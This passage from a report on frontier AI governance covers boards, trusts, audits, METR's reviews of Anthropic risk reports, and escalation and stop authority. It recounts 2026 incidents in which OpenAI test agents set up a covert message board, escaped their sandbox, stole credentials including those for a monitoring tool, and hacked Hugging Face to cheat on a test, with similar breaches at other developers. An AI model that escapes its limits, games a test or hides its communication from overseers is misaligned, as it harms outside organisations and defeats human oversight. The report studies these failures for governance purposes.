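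The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust could become more powerful as the founders leave.

Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, that stake would be worth very roughly $100 billion. The trustees can also enforce the agreement, as can the company and the founders' joint company, but those two may be the ones breaking it.

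### Founder control and conglomerates

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board, and his supervoting shares give him most of the shareholder votes. The directors can advise him and in principle dismiss him, but he can replace them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes such shares as a way to protect founders from shareholder pressure. A founder with this much control could therefore delay a dangerous model without losing his job over a fall in the share price, but no one else in the company could overrule him if he decided to release it.

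Anthropic's founders rely partly on the same argument. According to KSL, the prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The difference is that the founders cannot elect a majority of the board without the Trust.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose board also oversees search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of the shareholder votes between them. Because of its advertising profits, Alphabet can afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little except AI. But directors with so much else to oversee may give the model little attention, and no outside foundation or trust chooses them with AI safety in mind.

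### Directors' legal duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe them. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. Directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one but knowingly ignore its warnings.

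In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. By the same reasoning, the directors of a company that makes only AI models should have a way to hear about test results that suggest a model is dangerous.

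The duty is easy to meet, however, because shareholders have to show bad faith. A board that holds meetings, reads reports and then makes a reckless decision will usually escape liability. If shareholders do win, any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed. Courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law rather than to dangerous but legal business choices. California's SB 53 may extend the duty's reach, because it turns some breaches of a company's safety framework into breaches of law.

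Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. If the company is listed, they need as little as $2 million of stock, far less than the stake needed to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. But the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. A court is therefore unlikely to second-guess a board that studied the evidence and chose to release a model.

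### Whether these bodies constrain management

Supporters of these bodies can point to their legal powers and to members who seem willing to use them. OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive, and its safety committee now includes a public critic of the industry. The Trust's appointees held a majority of board seats until a vacancy ended it. A board can also influence managers without vetoing anything, since they may drop a plan they expect it to reject.

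Sceptics reply that the only open conflict ended with the chief executive back in charge. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have forced managers to delay a model they wanted to release. In February 2026, more than two years after it created the Trust, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. The trustees may have agreed with that decision or been unable to prevent it. The strongest limits on OpenAI came from state officials, who could have challenged its plans in court. An observer quoted by Fortune expects the company to ask them to relax those limits if the structure makes a share sale difficult.

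Both sides are arguing from very little evidence, because companies publish what powers their boards have but not when those boards disagree with management. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. A board that always agrees with management may have kept bad proposals from reaching it, or it may have approved everything. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Companies could show how their boards respond to that test by reporting each year how many releases a board committee delayed and how many times management asked it not to delay one.

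## Internal audit and outside audit

Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about risk from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is. Outside auditors can similarly tell the public, which sees far less than the board does, how reliable the company's assessment is.

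### What internal auditors examine

A safety team might test whether a coding model can help a gang break into a hospital's network. Internal auditors check whether the team's method is sound and whether staff followed it. People in AI also use "internal audit" loosely for any check by a company's own staff, including the model tests that internal auditors in the strict sense examine.

Schuett gives several reasons why a company's tests may mislead its board. Teams may be judging their own work, models may behave well only in tests, staff may never have tested for a particular ability, and laboratory results may be a poor guide to real use. Auditors can examine how staff choose their tests, compare those tests with other developers' tests, and sit in on discussions of the results. They can also check whether the company keeps to its safety framework. A pause in development would be so expensive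 that staff have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate and to comply only on paper.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit could check whether the tests and filters for hacking are effective. A system-level audit could check access controls, monitoring and incident response, and a governance-level audit could check who approves a release and on what evidence. Governance audits cost the least and their findings stay valid the longest, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures that could have reassured an auditor who read only the documents, but staff had left known software flaws unpatched.

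### Auditing a safety framework, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical company with the coding model has promised in its framework not to give any model new users or new powers until someone outside the team that built the model's safeguards has reviewed the evidence and an authorised manager has signed off. The internal auditors check whether the company keeps this promise.

An internal audit team needs a charter before it can start, setting out its purpose, its right to see records and question staff, and its reporting line to the board. The company also has to decide who will do the work. Its own employees know the systems and can stay inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in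 specialists when needed.

The auditors then write a plan for the board to approve. They start from the risk register, trace how each serious harm could happen, and list the controls that are supposed to prevent it. In an illustrative plan from Gomez and colleagues, the auditors spend 100 days on tests for dangerous cyber abilities, 100 on safety filters and 80 on incident response. Professional standards require auditors to reassess the underlying risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends doing so at least quarterly. A yearly audit may be too infrequent for a frontier AI company, since major models come out roughly every 110 days.

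Access determines how much the auditors can conclude. Organisation charts and written procedures show who is supposed to sign off, but the auditors need interviews, messages and system logs to find out who did, and when. They can read the most sensitive material in a clean room, a closed computing environment that prevents copying and records everything they do. A company can also grant access for a fixed period and at a limited rate, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the raw reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. If auditors can't see enough, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

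Next, the auditors break the promise into points they can test. As in their review of past releases, they check authority and unanswered objections. They also check whether the reviewer was independent of the builders and whether the approval came before the change took effect. They judge whether these rules would be adequate if everyone followed them, then examine a random sample of approvals to see whether people did.

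The findings go to management and the board. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine deletion rules erased the logs of an incident before staff could investigate it. The auditors rate the problem as medium, explain that it makes a repeat of the incident more likely, and recommend keeping logs of flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. A named manager replies with a plan and a deadline.

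The auditors return after the deadline to check whether the logs are still there. They close the finding only when they have evidence that the problem has been fixed, and they tell the board if the fix is overdue.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose the company approved thousands of small changes last year, such as giving a team access to an unreleased model, and 5% of the sign-offs were defective. Each randomly chosen sign-off has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that a sample of 40 contains no defective ones is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The auditors would need to examine at least 59 to bring that chance below 5%.

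This assumes they recognise every defect they see. The last column of the table shows what happens if they recognise only half, perhaps because they don't know enough about AI to tell a weak test from a strong one.

| Sign-offs examined | Chance of finding nothing if auditors recognise every defect | Chance of finding nothing if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 40 | 13% | 36% |
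| 59 | just under 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% |

The less skilled auditors would need to check 119 sign-offs, about twice as many as the experts, to bring their chance of finding no defects below 5%. If they could not recognise the defects at all, checking more sign-offs would not help.

Sampling works for routine approvals because there are many of them and no single one matters very much. If the company makes four major release decisions a year, the auditors can examine all of them, but four clean results are little evidence of how reliable the process is. Even if each decision had a 20% chance of being made badly, all four would be made well in 41% of years. It would take almost 15 years to collect 59 results, and by then the company would have changed its models, staff and rules many times.

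A defect rate is also the wrong measure when one bad release could do more damage than a thousand faulty access requests. Auditors should reconstruct each major decision from the evidence available at the time. They could check what the raw test results showed, what the summary left out, who objected and what changed as a result. They can still use samples to check the routine work behind a decision, such as monitoring staff's follow-up on alerts.

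An audit can also miss a problem because of its timing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous content. An auditor who checked whether the filter was running could have found such a gap, but eleven months can fall entirely between two annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest continuous, automated checks for such controls, though they note that somebody then has to check the automated system.

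### The limits of internal audit

Schuett expects internal audit to cause friction. Researchers and executives may find auditors distracting, or oppose them for fear of having mistakes exposed. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and perhaps for the company too, since a rushed launch can be costly. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

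Senior managers may also capture the auditors, gaining informal influence over people who are supposed to be independent of them. An auditor who hopes to join a research team might soften a finding about that team. A reporting line to the board doesn't prevent this, so Schuett wants outside reviewers as well.

The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to find faults, and few people know both AI and auditing. The profession has traditionally focused on finance, and no established method exists for auditing frontier AI. Schuett does not think these limits outweigh the benefits. That seems right for routine controls, where auditors can adapt methods from information technology. The case is weaker for judging whether a test of deception is any good, because experts still disagree about that.

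### What outsiders can check

News reports often call any outside examination of an AI company an audit, but outsiders do several different jobs.

| Job | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Whether the company acts on the results |
| Reviewing a risk report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion about risk? | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
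| Reviewing compliance | Does the company do what its framework promises? | Whether those promises are strong enough |
| Reviewing adequacy | Would the framework keep risk acceptably low if staff followed it? | Whether staff do follow it |

A board that receives only an internal audit or only an outside one can easily draw the wrong conclusion. For example, it may hear that experts admire the framework without learning that staff have never put parts of it into practice. METR, which has done much of the outside work so far, tests models and reviews risk reports. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything.

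In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks. They expect staff to follow the rules more closely when a review is coming, and think employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But staff may stay silent for fear of retaliation, or because a failed review could delay a launch and reduce the value of their shares. Private interviews and protection for people who speak up would help.

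No type of firm has all the skills needed for an outside compliance review. The Big Four accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo understand the models but had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that the two work together, although this makes it less clear who is responsible if the review misses something.

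One proposal describes an outside review at three levels of ambition. At the least ambitious level, an accounting firm reads high-level documents whenever the company chooses, and the company announces that a review took place. At the most ambitious level, the firm and outside specialists examine internal systems and interview staff every year. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain activities until it has fixed any failures in key areas. The public learns very little from the least ambitious version, because a company could fail its review and still truthfully announce that it had one.

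A thorough review creates security risks because the reviewer learns where the company is weak. To limit these risks, companies can record which files reviewers open and give each reviewer only what the task requires. Reviewers can take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

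### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public examples of outside review concern Anthropic's risk reports. In the summer of 2025, the company wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an outside check of this argument.

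METR saw the full text of Anthropic's report, an internal critique and unpublished test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to keep signs of bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

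This is good evidence that outside questions can lead a company to correct its account of its own work. But Anthropic's staff made the correction themselves, after looking again because METR asked. METR had planned a more independent check, interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published its review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

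METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR the five passages it planned to withhold. METR judged that publishing them would add little to public understanding of the risk. METR also learned that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that rewarded power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those tasks, which largely reassured METR. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It still doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a model hiding its goals, because the model might recognise that it was being tested.

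METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged them towards lower estimates.

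Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR removed the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. METR relied on its own tests and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A review that finishes after the release can improve the next report but can't inform the decision to release the model it covers.

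### Who controls the auditor

METR, which is funded by donations, does not accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This removes the most familiar conflict of interest, in which an auditor is lenient with a client to keep being paid. Homewood and colleagues add that a firm may hesitate to criticise a company that buys its advice or model tests. But METR still depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them, and a company can withdraw both.

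The companies also decide whether to invite a reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full outside reviews of its risk reports. His *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but had not. If the Trust or a board committee chose the reviewer, managers could not replace a harsh one with someone friendlier.

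Publication rights matter as much as money. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either of the two 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6. It did not, and its only effect on the wording was that METR rephrased one minor issue to protect confidential details. The veto may still have influenced METR, which knew while writing that Anthropic could suppress the result. METR wants companies to be able to remove sensitive information and nothing else.

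METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right of approval over the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

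METR disclosed the concessions it made to the companies. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. METR may have needed to make these concessions to get four competitors to take part, but they make the absence of criticism hard to interpret.

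Even an auditor with full access and freedom to publish needs a standard to judge against. METR assessed whether Anthropic's evidence was clear, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR itself agreed, but it had no agreed rule for how much evidence a company needs before it may call a risk "very low". METR staff contributed to the AEF-1 standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). That standard covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, so it can help people judge the evaluator, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

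A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own framework, but many of the framework's promises are too vague to violate. Homewood and colleagues cite a line in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may" seek advice from outside experts before final decisions. Anthropic would comply with that line whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues would replace such wording with a condition under which the company must consult experts. An auditor could then check whether the condition arose and whether the company consulted the experts.

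Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. The managers of an AI company write its safety framework and can usually change it, so they can pass a review they would otherwise fail by weakening the framework's promises. The outside audits promised under the White House accord will have the same problem if they check companies only against the companies' own policies. A reviewer can reduce the problem by judging each decision against the version of the framework in force at the time, and by reporting every promise the company has weakened since the last review.

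## How warnings travel and who can stop the work

An internal audit takes weeks, but a warning during a dangerous test may need to reach someone within an hour who can stop the test. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the power to act on it. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, test or release. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's case is the best documented, and its staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in.

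### From a first sign to a halt

Suppose that during a hacking test, the hypothetical company's coding model connects to a computer outside the test. The table shows what has to happen next.

| Step | What has to happen | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or a monitor notices the connection | Nobody monitors this kind of test, or the model hides what it did |
| Recognition | Someone realises that the model has crossed a boundary | Models often behave oddly in tests, so staff take it for a glitch |
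| Escalation | The news reaches someone who can act | The person who noticed doesn't know whom to tell, or fears the consequences of a false alarm |
| Decision | That person stops the test | Stopping has a certain cost today, while the harm is uncertain |
| Restart | Someone confirms that staff understand the cause and have fixed it | The team repairs the fault it can see and wants to catch up on its schedule |

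Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps from a warning to a halt works 90% of the time, independently. A warning then leads to a halt about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and even perfect monitors would raise this only to 73%. Adding a second, separate route with the same odds would raise it to 88%. But if both routes end with the same executive, the figure is 83%, and adding more routes that end with that executive cannot raise it above 90%.

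### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the test in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Many copies of each model, called agents, worked on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the later damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

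In late May an internal team saw an agent using a company software server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report dates the first internet access through that server to 26 May. The team should have told the risk owner for cyberattack and the security staff. OpenAI explains that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes it easy for each group to assume the other will deal with it.

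On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They understood what the agents were doing, but the warning failed because they misjudged how serious it was. People can get used to warning signs that have not yet led to disaster, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. A decision to let the test continue should have gone to someone with the authority to accept the risk, after advice from safety specialists.

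The agents then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although two groups of staff had already seen it. A central risk team that received both groups' reports could have made the connection.

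OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about but had not understood why it mattered that agents were cooperating and escaping their limits. By the next day, the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. The restart was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in, because the tests were already paused and nobody needed the courage to stop them.

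Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's network. Staff began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched credentials taken in the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

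The last alert led to a halt within about a day, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had ended. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI security engineer said staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. OpenAI's technical report gives more credit to the company's own alert, but even by that account, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

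OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because staff improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident. Monitors can also become targets. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

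### Whether a formal gate applied to the tests

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting, covers only some of the models that stay inside the company, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group had to review the research model. Even a review would not necessarily have required anyone to approve a particular test or its restart after a security incident.

OpenAI says its safety governance processes have reviewed the investigation and the remedies, and names the Safety Advisory Group and the board-level Safety and Security Committee. Its published timeline includes no decision by either body before the breach. The advisory group could have set the conditions for running and restarting dangerous tests. The board committee could have asked whether those conditions had been set, but it would have been poorly placed to assess an alert on a Saturday in June.

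Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under the framework, who had done this and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) wrote that these questions remained unanswered. Without the answers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke its own rules or had no rule for this situation. It needs better enforcement in the first case and a new approval step in the second.

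Former OpenAI director Helen Toner (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that policy focuses on release dates and overlooks how companies use their most advanced models internally. She suggests running the usual pre-release tests on the best internal models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, which would show outsiders what those models can do. This would not have prevented the July breach, because the models escaped during this kind of test. Companies that test more often also need safer ways to run the tests and clear rules for stopping them.

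### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some agents refused to take part, but Casar notes that none alerted a human.

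The researchers spent six days on site over three visits. They had planned only one visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

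The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and when. Anyone investigating the governance failure would have to interview the team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff who let the test continue in June, and whoever approved the restart in July.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If several teams had shared such a log before the breach, the staff who received the June alert could have found the May observation in it and treated the alert as part of a pattern.

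### Warnings that reached the top

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' version of the report, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to a summary published with the article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

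The employees seem to have identified a real weakness, because OpenAI later acknowledged that its reasoning monitors had not covered the tests. Executives could have checked the warning with little effort by asking for a list of tests that ran without monitoring. However, executives at a large company hear many warnings, and the correct ones look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time.

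This failure differs from the one in late May. The employees knew whom to tell and their warning arrived, so a better reporting channel would have helped only if it led to someone else. The Safety and Security Committee was the natural choice, since its members had no release schedule to meet. This works only if employees can contact the committee without permission from the executives who rejected their warning.

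### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the incident. It is adding rules to its incident response plan about which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each is and which teams have to respond. The plan will also specify who can pause or end a test, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

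Under its most specific new rule, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI summons staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of being summoned that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if nobody responds.

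Under the new rule, staff would have needed a good reason to let the June test continue, but at the time they let it run because they saw no need to stop it. The June alert was not false, so the rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The weak point is that classification, since someone could easily have given an alert about probing inside a network a lower rating, as the on-call staff in effect did.

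The two periods can total an hour. Agents in the July incident sent an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, so they could share a lot of information before anyone had to stop them. But the attack took days to develop, and a halt within an hour of the first messages would probably have prevented it.

Stopping a model everywhere took much longer. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. But on 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company. Until those tools work, someone with full authority to stop a model may not know everywhere it is running.

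These rules added to the training pauses and wider monitoring that OpenAI had announced in August. Outsiders kept finding earlier incidents. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, according to the programmer Simon Willison's running log of accidental attacks by AI models (Willison, 2026). The week before that disclosure, the same researchers and a colleague had reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. In October, an OpenAI executive told the Australian parliament that further monitoring now let staff intervene immediately if a model in training reached the internet improperly.

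### How other developers found and disclosed their incidents

The table compares OpenAI's incident with those of three other companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers.

| Organisation | When the incidents happened | How it found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July 2026 | Its own alert on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face | 21 July |
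| Anthropic | From April | A review of old tests, begun on 23 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | An alert from its security team on 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | During testing; no date given | Not disclosed | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May | Learned of them at the end of July | 18 September, after a press inquiry |

For about three months, Anthropic failed to notice the earliest of three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Staff found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and the company then responded quickly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and told its contractor and the affected organisations four days later. Neither of the two organisations it managed to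 reach had noticed the intrusion.

AISI was much quicker. It had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) states that the security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's research systems during a routine test. By then the agents had been acting without permission for three days, far longer than the hour that OpenAI now aims for.

Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had learned of them. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) first reported Meta's case. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had judged that its incidents did not require public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Those reasons may justify a low severity rating, but another developer could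 still have used the information to check its own tests. Anthropic, for example, began its review only because OpenAI had published.

One contractor, Irregular, ran tests involved in incidents at all four companies. Anthropic's tests had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither noticed. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic also described Irregular's role, but said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's approach is safer, because a company that hands a dangerous test to a contractor still needs its own risk owner with the power to stop the test.

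Anthropic also set conditions for restarting paused work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its internal hacking tests briefly and its higher-risk training for several weeks. Before resuming the tests, it built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape its sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed before each test. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. At the end of August, some of the riskiest training tasks were still paused until staff could review them by hand.

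Human review can fail too. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use too long. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, because an engineer can end the pause by wrongly deciding that an alert is false. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each dismissal and having auditors recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

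### Speaking up and safety culture

Employees can notice problems that monitors can't detect, such as a schedule that is too short or a manager who has started to ignore alerts, but they need a safe way to report them. In the hypothetical company, a tester who thinks a hacking test is unsafe would normally tell the research lead. If the research lead dismisses the concern, the tester should be able to go to the chief risk officer, the internal auditors or a board committee, anonymously if she prefers. Whoever receives the concern should record it, reply by a fixed date and explain what the company will do.

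Anonymity offers little protection when only a few people know about a problem, so the company also has to prevent retaliation. The law protects some employees who report outside the company, but an employee may still worry about losing a promotion, shares or a good reference.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that shape how people treat risk, including when nobody is checking. It determines whether staff use the formal channels. An engineer may be authorized in writing to stop a test but never do it, because the last person who did spent a month defending the decision.

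Companies can use anonymous surveys to partly measure whether employees feel safe raising concerns. Questions about events are more useful than questions about values, since almost everyone will agree that safety matters. A survey could ask whether employees kept a concern to themselves in the past year, and what happened to the last colleague who delayed a launch. The number of concerns raised is hard to interpret alone, because a low number can mean either that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them.

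After each incident, a company can also measure the time between the first sign that anyone noticed and the halt. At OpenAI this was about eight weeks, from late May to 20 July. Auditors could run drills by planting a realistic alert in a harmless test and timing how long someone takes to stop the test. Drills would show whether the on-call staff know their powers, but not whether an executive would accept a costly delay.

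The public evidence from AI companies consists mostly of individual cases. In 2024, the Sun Journal reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Its three sources stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The New York Times' account of the 2026 warnings describes the same pressure from release dates. The safety employees OpenAI dismissed that autumn said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. These reports may overstate the problem, since satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist. Still, three similar complaints in about two years deserve more than a general assurance that the company values safety.

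Leaders also appear willing to accept major disruptions to their company's work for safety. In April 2026, before it knew of its incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It required staff to recertify each repaired task before using it again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work.

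Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in the system rather than for someone to punish. This makes it safer for an engineer to admit that she dismissed an alert. It works less well when senior managers decide to keep to a schedule despite a clear warning, because they also control the system that investigators would blame.

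## How other high-hazard industries organise risk governance

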